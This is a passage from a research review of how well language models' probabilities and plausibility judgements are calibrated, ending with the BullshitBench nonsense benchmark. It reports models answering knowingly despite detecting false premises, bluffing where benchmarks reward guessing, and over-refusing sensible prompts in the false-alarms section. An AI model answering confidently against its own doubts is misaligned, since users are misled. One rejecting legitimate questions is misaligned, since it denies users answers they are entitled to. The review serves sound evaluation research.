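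Suppose a test contains 70 impossible statements, as many as Hu and colleagues wrote, and none of them holds. The upper limit on the true rate is then 3/70, or about 4%. The chance of this result would be 93% if the true rate were one in a thousand and almost exactly 100% if it were one in a billion, so the result barely distinguishes the two rates. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 statements, none of which holds, and lowering it to one in a billion would take about three billion.

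The limit is also a poor estimate of the probability. Giving each of the 70 events a probability of 3/70 would imply that about three of them happen. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with whatever else is known. For plausibility, much of that knowledge comes from physics, which is enough to conclude that fire does not chill drinks without making 3,000 attempts. But a researcher who relies on physics should say so, and should not present the model's "one in a billion" as confirmed by the test.

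### Scoring a predicted spread of answers

When a plausibility score is compared with the spread of human answers, the target for each statement is the share of people who gave each answer, instead of a single outcome. Suppose 100 people classify "baking a cake inside an air fryer", and two models predict how the answers will divide.

| | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
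| People | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Against the majority answer, "improbable", both models are correct, and B looks better because it is fully confident. Two simple measures compare each prediction p with the human shares h:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ | p − h |

squared distance = Σ (p − h)²

The total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move to another category to make the two rows match. It is 0.16 for A and 0.45 for B. The squared distances are 0.04 and 0.34, so A is the closer match by both measures.

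These measures ignore the order of the categories. If everybody rates an event "very likely" on the five-point scale used by Zhang and colleagues, the measures score predictions of "likely" and "impossible" as equally wrong. For rating scales, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on predicting disagreement, used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale the predicted ratings must move to match the real ones. The distance is 1 for "likely" and 4 for "impossible". "Nonsense" does not belong on such a scale, so it needs a separate comparison.

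The number of raters limits what any of these measures can show. If opinion is evenly split, the share of raters who accept a statement has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and 7 points with 50. With very few raters, distances based on absolute differences also favour overconfident predictions. Suppose 70% of people would accept a statement, but only one person judges it. The expected absolute error is 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.30 for a prediction of 1. With squared errors, the prediction of 0.7 does better, with an expected error of 0.21 compared with 0.30.

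Baan and colleagues estimated how close a good prediction could realistically come by drawing 20 of the 100 human answers to each item and using the share of each answer to predict its share in the full set. RoBERTa's predictions were much further off, even after temperature scaling. The comparison slightly favours the human samples, because their 20 answers are among the 100.

If researchers remap the scores, they should fit the map to the same standard. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared maps fitted on majority labels with maps fitted on the human spread, using small, older models. The majority-label maps matched the spread less well in all nine comparisons, which is unsurprising because only the other maps were fitted to it. The average difference in squared distance was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for pictures, where people disagreed less.

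### Why nonsense needs its own outcome

Assigning a probability to an event, even a probability of zero, requires knowing what would count as the event happening. Nobody can say what would count as "chilling a drink using yesterday". Nonsensical statements like this one therefore shouldn't be treated as events with a probability of zero, even though people rate them about as unlikely as impossible ones.

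Counting such statements as ordinary failures also makes the model's scores look better than they are. Suppose a researcher adds 100 nonsensical statements to the worked example, the model gives each a score of zero, and the researcher records that none of them holds. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.11, and the ranking measure rises from 0.73 to 0.91, even though the scores for the original 100 statements are no more accurate than before.

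A score of zero also rules out the possibility that a sentence makes sense, yet many supposedly meaningless sentences do once they have a context. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised assigning a probability of exactly zero only to logical falsehoods, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Asking about sense and likelihood separately avoids these problems. Suppose a model gives a 0.9 chance that people will find the statement meaningful and a 0.2 chance that it holds if it is meaningful. Multiplying these numbers yields three outcomes that add up to one:

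- The statement makes sense and holds: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
- It makes sense and does not hold: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- It makes no sense: 0.10.

The log score then splits into a part for sense and a part for likelihood. If people call the statement nonsense, the model's score depends only on the 0.10, not on its estimate of the likelihood. The first number has to be checked against the share of people who find the statement meaningful, because counting events in the world can't provide a standard for it.

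### A minimal reporting checklist

1. State what would make a score of 0.7 correct. For frequencies, also state which situations count.
2. Name the model and version, describe how the raw score became a probability, and identify the statements used to fit the map.
3. Give the number of statements of each kind and the share that hold.
4. Show a reliability diagram with the number of statements in each bin and error bars.
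5. Report the Brier score next to that of a constant forecast, along with a measure of ranking. If ECE appears, give the bins and the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance.
6. Where no statement in a group holds, give the upper limit of 3/n instead of zero.
7. For a spread of human answers, give the number of raters per statement and the distance between two groups of raters.
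8. Report judgements of nonsense separately, and leave those statements out of the calibration figures for likelihood.

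## How well calibrated language models are

Training rewards a base model for being calibrated, but only to how often words occur in text. The training loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that come next, which is the log score from the previous section. Suppose a model gives "shovel" a probability of 0.7 in a certain kind of sentence, but writers use the word in only 60% of such sentences. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss by about 0.03 bits per sentence, so training pushes the model towards that correction.

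The resulting probabilities describe what people write, so even a perfectly calibrated base model inherits reporting bias.

The probability that a model produces an answer can also differ from its confidence in that answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model with 60% confidence in an answer will be right most often if it gives that answer every time. It then produces the answer with probability 1, which looks overconfident only if researchers treat that probability as the model's confidence, as they do in many calibration studies.

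### Grouping answers by meaning

Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated answers, because the probability of one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore had models answer each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning. For most questions, another model, Qwen3-14B, extracted a short answer from each response and grouped the answers that matched. For most of the mathematics questions, a program compared the final results.

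The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model is right if that group matches the correct answer. If 35 of 50 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

#### Why this calibration could arise

The proposed explanation extends the argument about "shovel" to whole answers. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. Multiplying the probability of every response in the largest group by about 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, would lower the confidence to 0.6 and reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss.

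They assume, but do not prove, that training finds such corrections when they are easy to learn. They argue that a correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how often it would give each answer. This is likely for a question about the capital of France, but less likely for a long calculation, where the result usually depends on steps that the model has not yet written.

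The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would divide. They used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a set of school mathematics problems. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this division well.

#### Base models, tuned models and reasoning

The full study consisted of more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The questions covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, trivia and difficult facts. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments. This was true even of models with less than a billion parameters, although they got many more questions wrong.

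Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The type of tuning seems to matter. In a comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between answers. Unlike preference training, training on example answers uses the same loss as the original training. The abstract of the conference version (ICLR 2026) attributes the miscalibration to instruction tuning in general, but this comparison supports a narrower claim about preference training and reinforcement learning.

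Similarly, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards, according to OpenAI charts reproduced in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

Writing out intermediate steps also disrupted calibration in mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. Confidence was the share of worked solutions that reached the same result, so 30 out of 50 would give 0.6. On the school problems, however, the most common result was almost always correct. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out steps were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

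None of these questions asked how plausible an event is, and all had a correct answer that reliable text would support. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect models to be as well calibrated on questions about popular misconceptions, because a model can match what people write about a misconception and still be confidently wrong. The same should apply to events that writers report more or less often than they happen.

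### Chances stated in the text

If a prompt states the relevant chance, a model doesn't have to learn it from a biased corpus. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences such as one in which Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and takes out a marble whose colour the model must predict. The probability that the next word is "red" should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

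Twelve instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were tested and explicitly told to match their probabilities to the numbers. The table shows the marble results as the average error in the probability of one colour, converted from the published distances.

| Source of the probabilities | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Always 70% for the more numerous colour | 11 |
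| Random numbers between 27% and 73% | 19 |
| GPT-3.5, the best model | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 28 |
| Always 100% for the more numerous colour | 33 |
| Always 100% for the colour mentioned first | 50 |

Random numbers did better than every model because they stayed near the middle, while the models put too much probability on one colour. On average, the models' answers had roughly half the entropy they should have had. In the open models, which were available with and without instruction tuning, the tuning sharply reduced the entropy.

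The errors also depended on irrelevant details. When the prompt mentioned purple marbles before white ones, GPT-4o mini favoured purple in all 100 combinations of numbers. With white first, it tended to favour whichever colour had more marbles. The frequency of the numbers in text also affected the results, but in different directions for base and tuned models.

These results are strong evidence against using the probability of the next word as an estimate of a chance, but weaker evidence about what a model would say if asked for the chance of drawing a red marble. A model can continue the story with "red" every time and still work out that the chance is 99 in 197. *Express Your Doubts* draws this distinction between the probability of the next word and the chance a model states.

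### Judging whether a claim is true

Researchers can also ask a model how likely a claim is to be true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), models proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was correct. Large models did fairly well, and calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement when they grouped base models' answers by meaning, so the benefit of size seems to depend on how confidence is measured.

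Results for later models conflict. Lovering and colleagues cite a 2024 study of short factual questions that found GPT models well calibrated, and a 2025 study of extremely hard questions that found the opposite. Difficulty alone could explain this, because a model that is equally confident on both sets will look much more overconfident on the harder one. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

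#### A model trained to score plausibility

Another approach is to train a model specifically for this task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained *Vera* to give any commonsense statement a plausibility score from 0 to 1. They made about 400,000 true and false training statements by turning questions and answers from 19 collections into sentences. Another 6 million came from two databases of everyday facts, where a program made false statements by replacing the subject of a true one with a random subject.

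Vera starts from the part of the T5 language model that reads text, which has about 5 billion parameters. Its training combined three goals:

- to label each statement as true or false;
- to pick the true statement from a group that answers the same question;
- to give statements with the same label similar internal activity.

The raw scores were overconfident, so the researchers corrected them with temperature scaling.

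| Model | Collections used in training | New collections, similar tasks | New collections, less similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 79.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 72.4% | 77.4% | 70.3% |

The figures for GPT-4 may be too low because the researchers had no access to its token probabilities. The comparison also provides little evidence about its successors.

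Vera's expected calibration error was at most 3% in all three groups of collections. The figure for the familiar collections slightly understates the error because the researchers used the same statements to choose the temperature, but the new collections are a fair test. The error rose to as much as 8% on statements written by other language models.

In a small test on 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT and 27 corrected versions, Vera flagged 20 of the errors and two of the corrected versions. For example, it gave a score of 0.04 to the claim that a marble sinks in mercury because the marble is less dense, and 0.96 to the claim that it floats.

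These are good results for a single number that anyone can compute from a sentence, but they are based on whether statements are correct, not how often events happen. Vera also scores statements outside its intended scope, so a low score could mean that a statement is either false or nonsensical. Liu, Wang and colleagues add that paraphrasing or negating a statement can lead to wrong scores.

### Comparing estimates with population statistics

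The most direct way to check whether a model's numbers match the real world is to compare them with counts. National surveys record how many people have a certain income, illness or habit, whether or not anybody finds the answer worth writing about.

#### Predicting income

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on data about 160,000 people from the American Community Survey. They gave each model ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. These facts do not determine the answer, so a good model should often give a probability well away from 0 and 1.

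The researchers obtained each probability in two ways, by comparing the token probabilities of the answers A and B in a multiple-choice question and by asking the model to state a number. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) and the ranking measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, stated number | Ranking, multiple choice | Ranking, stated number |
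|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The language models were better than a logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million survey responses at ranking people by how likely they were to earn more than $50,000. But they were far worse calibrated on the multiple-choice question. Base models gave probabilities too close to 0.5, and tuned models gave ones too close to 0 or 1. About 37% of the people in the test earned more than $50,000, so a forecaster who said 0.37 for everybody would have a Brier score of about 0.23, and eight of the 17 models did worse.

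Asking for a number improved calibration in eight of the nine tuned models but slightly worsened ranking. Results for base models were mixed. This suggests that the overconfidence of tuned models comes partly from how they choose between answers, and that they can give better estimates than those taken from their token probabilities.

In each of the five prediction tasks, at least one model was well calibrated, but it was not always the same one. Anyone choosing a model for a new task therefore needs labelled data to find out which one to trust. Good overall calibration can also hide errors about particular groups. In the multiple-choice test, tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Most other models showed no difference this large.

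#### Estimating rates directly

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know real-world rates. They wrote 169 tasks based on ten US sources on topics such as health, drug use, spending, education and crime. One task covers marijuana use by age. In the indirect version, the model answers whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and the researchers convert the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a rate. In the direct version, the model picks the probability from a list of ranges such as 0–5%.

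The scoring compares the model's distance from the true rates with that of an uninformed baseline:

score = 100 × max(1 − model's distance / baseline's distance, 0)

When the outcome is yes or no and several facts about a person are known, the baseline is the better of two simple rules. One rule gives every answer the same probability, and the other always gives the more common answer. To see how the score works, suppose 10% of younger people and 30% of older people have an illness, and the two groups are equally large.

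| Estimates for younger and older people | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% (the truth) | 0 | 100 |
| 0% and 0% (always "no") | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20% and 20% (the overall rate) | 0.2 | 50 |
| 20% and 40% (the right gap, but too high) | 0.2 | 50 |

The best open models scored 22 with indirect questions and 41 with direct ones when the tasks involved one known fact about a person, such as age. With two to five known facts, they scored 17 and 33. As in the income test, asking the models for the number gave better results than reading it from the answer probabilities.

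GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of 63 tasks. But a forecaster who knows only the overall rate and applies it to everybody would have scored 46 on average. Plečko and colleagues note that if the scale were reset so that this forecaster scored zero, every model would score close to zero. They conclude that language models do not have robust knowledge of these distributions.

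That conclusion is fair for anyone who wants to use the estimates without checking them, but the scores alone don't fully support it. The last two rows of the example show that a model can estimate the difference between groups exactly and still score no better than one that estimates no difference. The overall-rate forecaster is also given the true rate, which the models have to estimate.

The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 web access on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero again on all of them. Because the formula turns every negative value into zero, the estimates could have improved a good deal without changing the score.

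*Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' answers with survey answers on subjects such as religious attendance and political ideology. A baseline that always gave the centre of the survey's answers was more accurate than the median model on every question, however the researchers obtained the models' answers. Models beat this baseline on 157 of 4,440 scores for demographic subgroups (3.5%). Much of the models' accuracy, which looked high in absolute terms, came from staying close to the centre of the survey's answers.

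These tests concern people in the United States, and their questions about drug use or ideology are harder than a question about whether people dig with shovels or forks. But the tests still show that a model can separate likely from unlikely cases much better than it can estimate how likely each one is.

### Why plausible errors remain

Better calibration to text would not stop a base model from producing falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. A system that cannot tell them apart should therefore produce some errors.

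They start with a set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements V and errors E. They then imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training text and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, so that a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

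error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model produces an error. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training text.

To prove the bound, suppose that a share a of all possible errors lies above the cutoff. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at least a. Suppose also that a share b of the training text lies below the cutoff. The model must then give statements below the cutoff a total probability of at least b − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so errors below the cutoff have a probability of at least b − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the errors above the cutoff,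 the model produces errors with a probability of at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ. The test is half errors and half training text, so a + b is twice the misclassification rate.

When a model is asked for someone's birthday, there are 364 possible wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 20% of the statements and δ is 2%, it must produce errors at least 37% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also link the error rate for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, to how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear in that text exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

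The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, that possible errors far outnumber valid statements, and that δ is small. The first assumption makes the result conservative, since real text contains many errors. For the third, the researchers again argue that if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities above the cutoff would lower the training loss. However, a small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it.

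The inequality still allows a model to avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to every question it cannot answer, but such a model no longer matches the training text, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training could move models in this direction but that common benchmarks discourage it. Nine of the ten they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so guessing always has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. They suggest telling models the required confidence t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

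A wrong birthday is just as plausible as the right one, so a perfect plausibility score would give both the same value and could not filter out this kind of error. The analysis leaves out nonsensical strings because the best models rarely produce them, but the inequality still holds if they count as errors.

### Obeying the rules of probability

Some errors in a set of scores are visible without any knowledge of the world. If a statement has a probability of 0.7, its negation must have a probability of 0.3. The probability that two statements are both true can't be higher than the probability of either one alone.

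Sentence probabilities are unsuitable for testing whether a model follows the rules of probability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are only two of billions of possible strings, so their probabilities add up to almost nothing. Another rule is that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. The string "Ana is a teacher and she owns a laptop" can never be more probable than its opening, "Ana is a teacher", so a model would pass this test even if its probabilities were random. Researchers therefore need scores for how likely a claim is to be true.

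Vera's published examples include four pairs in which exactly one statement can be true.

| Claim and its opposite | Score of claim | Score of opposite | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lunar eclipse can / cannot follow a solar eclipse the next day | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.34 |
| A triangle can / cannot have a diagonal | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| If A sits next to B and B next to C, A must / may not sit next to C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
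| 70 is smaller / larger than 58 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Vera is well calibrated on average, yet its scores for the eclipse statements are too high by 0.34 in total, regardless of which statements are true. The four pairs were chosen to illustrate ChatGPT's mistakes, so they can't show how common this is. The same check works on any number of claims and needs no labels. When every claim is paired with its negation, half of the statements must be true, so an average score far from 0.5 reveals miscalibration. Passing the check proves little, because a model that scores everything 0.5 also passes.

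*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) proposes a framework for stating such requirements as logical rules. It treats each possible next token as the proposition that this token is a valid continuation of the text.

#### Whether a model ought to be consistent

People who hold contradictory beliefs are making a mistake. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that base models do not generally have beliefs, so it makes no sense to require them to be consistent. A belief is defective if it is false, but a base model's internal states serve only to predict text, so a false state that helps with prediction is not defective. Since the training text contradicts itself, a model that learned it faithfully would reproduce the contradictions.

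Further training can change this if developers reward truthful answers. The model's internal states then have the additional purpose of being true, which two contradictory states cannot both fulfill. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that rules of consistency can apply to models tuned for truthfulness, and perhaps also to models connected to cameras or trained on text selected for its truth. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true rather than what is true.

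Rules about probabilities also require a measure of how strongly a model believes something. The researchers ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and take the share of "yes", as in the yes-or-no questions discussed earlier. They also count other ways to agree, such as "indeed", and to disagree. They leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure", because whether such phrases match the strength of the model's belief is a separate question. This measure would not work for a model that lies.

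This measure makes "yes" and "no" add up to one within a single question. A model's strengths of belief in p and in the negation of p come from two separate questions, so they need not add up to one. They could be 0.75 and 0.5, for example, which add up to 1.25.

The philosophical question matters less to someone who wants to use the scores. An editor who treats them as probabilities will be misled when a claim and its negation both score above 0.5, even if the base model has no beliefs and violates no norm.

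## Checking whether a model objects to nonsense in conversation

Most people who use a chatbot ask it questions and take the premises for granted, and never ask it to score a claim. If a question makes no sense, a useful reply points this out. A model that simply answers may have failed to detect the problem, or may have detected it and answered anyway, and the reply can look the same in both cases.

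### Why a model may notice a problem and still answer

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. A model can also interpret nonsense charitably, as people did when Olsen and Padó put odd sentences in context. For example, it may treat a meaningless term as a figure of speech and answer the nearest sensible question.

There is some evidence that models detect more than their answers show, as with the stories about the vegetarian and her cheeseburger. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from Reddit users, half of which rested on a false assumption. On the ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, the models' confidence in their answers separated the two halves at no better than 0.58, while directions in their internal activity reached 0.74 to 0.78.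 When asked whether a question's premise was sound, four of the models scored 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth accepted nearly every premise.

The internal directions do better partly because they were fitted to the same kind of question they were tested on. A probe that Wagner trained on a different collection scored only 0.65 to 0.70, about as well as asking most of the models directly.

Reasoning models sometimes express doubt about a false claim and then support it anyway. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) examined 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of these cases, it then made small mistakes while gathering supporting evidence, which added up to a confident wrong answer. The models seem to have reasoned their way out of the uncertainty rather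 than hidden it to please the user. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

### BullshitBench

The best-known test of whether chatbots object to nonsense is Peter Gostev's BullshitBench. The second version, *BullshitBench v2* (Gostev, 2026), has 100 prompts: 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The prompts use 13 techniques to make nonsense sound expert, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it does not belong.

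One legal prompt concerns the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which means that they must act in the company's interest. A paragraph owes nobody anything, so it cannot have more or less of this duty. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge each response to such a prompt and give it one of three grades:

- Clear pushback (2 points): the response rejects the premise, for example by explaining that duties belong to directors and that no such measure exists.
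- Partial challenge (1 point): the response raises a problem but still works with the premise.
- Accepted nonsense (0 points): the response treats the question as valid.

Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that fiduciary intensity "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it", and then built a scoring system for it. All three judges scored this response 0. Under the grading instructions, judges consider whether the user would still believe the premise after reading the response, and this user probably would.

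Some of the prompts are not category mistakes. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes a question about how far the font weight of a company's invoices, as opposed to the colours of its dashboards, explains changes in its quarterly earnings. The idea is absurd, but a bolder font could conceivably lead some customers to pay sooner, so of the four categories, the effect fits "improbable" better than "inconceivable". BullshitBench therefore tests whether models object to bad questions phrased in expert language, which is a broader ability than telling nonsense from impossibility.

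#### Results by developer

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of responses that clearly pushed back ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |
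| Alibaba | | Qwen 3.5: 78% |
| xAI | | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent): 67% |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek V3.2: 13% |
| Mistral | | Mistral Large: 2% |

Until late 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Larger models tend to do better, but size cannot explain why DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored so far below Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion. Arena concludes that developers can train models to object to nonsense, and the jump in scores between Claude generations is consistent with that.

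In May 2026, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5. Of the 100 prompts, it clearly pushed back on 34, partially challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the headline measure, it did worse than GPT-5.4 did at its best setting. How far it trails the leaders depends heavily on whether partial challenges count, since including them raises its total from 34 to 73. These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

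For a field with only 15 prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so small differences within a single field mean little.

#### More reasoning often did not help

Arena found that longer reasoning did not reliably make models object more often, and in several model families it made them object less. It suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of questioning the premise.

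Reasoning had a small average effect on scores. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis of 8,000 published responses, compared 25 pairs of configurations that differed only in reasoning. Reasoning raised the score for eight models, lowered it for 11 and made no clear difference for six. On the scale from 0 to 2, Claude models gained an average of 0.04 points and the others lost 0.04. Among the others, OpenAI's models lost an average of 0.09 points and Moonshot's lost 0.27.

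### Does the test reward a style of refusal?

Ashita Orbis objects that the benchmark's charts are labelled "detection rate" although the grades measure how a model responds. A model that notices the nonsense but helps anyway can get the same 0 as one that doesn't notice it. The Gemini response about fiduciary intensity is an example. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found explicit signs that the model had noticed the nonsense in 194 of the 3,242 responses graded as acceptance, or 6%.

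This figure is rough because the search probably missed many accepting responses that recognized the nonsense. Only about a third of the responses with clear pushback contained such phrases. But even a generous correction hardly changes the comparison between developers. Giving each of the 194 responses 1 point instead of 0 would raise Anthropic's average from 1.35 to 1.36 and OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78. Ashita Orbis also tried counting every response that called the premise a metaphor or an analogy, even though accepting responses used such language more often than objecting ones. This reduced Anthropic's lead over OpenAI only from 0.58 to 0.52.

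A second part of the objection is that the grading may put long responses at a disadvantage, because the judges have to decide whether the answer outweighs the pushback. Claude's responses averaged about 1,500 characters, and those of independently developed models about 3,900. When reasoning made responses longer, scores tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.38. Ashita Orbis takes this as evidence that the harm from reasoning is an artefact of the grading.

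However, the correlation would also arise if length had no effect on the judges, because a model that accepts a meaningless question has to invent an answer, which takes more words than rejecting the question. The critique's own example can be read either way. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened its response to a legal prompt with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and scored 2. With reasoning, it called the prompt "a magnificent question", drew on psychology to answer it, and scored 0. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second response, but a user who read its opening would conclude that the question was sound.

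The choice of judges does not seem to explain Claude's lead. The GPT judge gave OpenAI's models 0.26 points more than the other two judges did, while the Claude judge was slightly stricter than the others with Anthropic's models. However, at least one judge differed from the rest on 30% of the responses.

The critic's own essay, *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, contains the best reply to the objection. If a user asks about an invented medical concept and receives a treatment plan based on it, the user may be harmed whether or not the model recognised that the concept was invented. A test of visible behaviour is therefore appropriate for choosing a chatbot. As a measure of whether a model can tell sense from nonsense, the test gives only a lower limit, and only if the model does not object to everything. Ashita Orbis proposes grading recognition and communication separately, which would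 serve both purposes.

### False alarms

All 100 prompts in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a program that replied "This question makes no sense" to everything would get a perfect score. To rule this out, a test needs sensible prompts as well. Balanced accuracy then combines the two results:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of nonsense prompts rejected + share of sensible prompts accepted)

Suppose two models and this simple program each receive 100 nonsense prompts and 100 sensible ones.

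| | Nonsense prompts rejected | Sensible prompts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 30 | 82.5% |
| Model B | 80 | 2 | 89% |
| Program that rejects everything | 100 | 100 | 50% |

On the nonsense prompts alone, A looks clearly better than B. With the sensible prompts included, B comes out ahead.

Balanced accuracy still understates how much false alarms matter, because it gives sensible and nonsense prompts equal weight, while most real questions make sense. If 100 of every 10,000 questions are nonsense, A would object to 95 nonsense questions and 2,970 sensible ones, while B would object to 80 nonsense questions and 198 sensible ones. About 97% of A's objections would be mistaken, compared with 71% of B's.

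The sensible prompts should match the nonsense ones in vocabulary and style, or a model could do well by objecting to any unfamiliar jargon. For example, the prompt about fiduciary intensity could be paired with a question about which fiduciary duties directors owe when they approve a board resolution. Some controls should be real questions that sound like nonsense, such as how a quark's colour changes when it emits a gluon. "Colour" is a standard term for a property of quarks, so a model that rejects this question is reacting to its wording.

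*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small language model, one that runs on users' own devices, on 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. The model declined or corrected only 31% of them. It refused just 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, which shows that it was not generally cautious. Its balanced accuracy was about 65%, and almost all of the shortfall came from missed false premises.

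Wagner found the opposite failure after instructing a model to check the premises of the Reddit questions. The model challenged sound and false premises alike, with 57% false challenges. On a test with only flawed questions, the instruction would have looked like an improvement. Using the internal probe to decide when to give the instruction tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

### Nonsense, false premises and missing information

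A question can be unanswerable without being nonsense. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The 20 models include base models and several training stages of the same model. The paper groups the unanswerable questions into six types. The dog example below is from the paper, and the others are invented.

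| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
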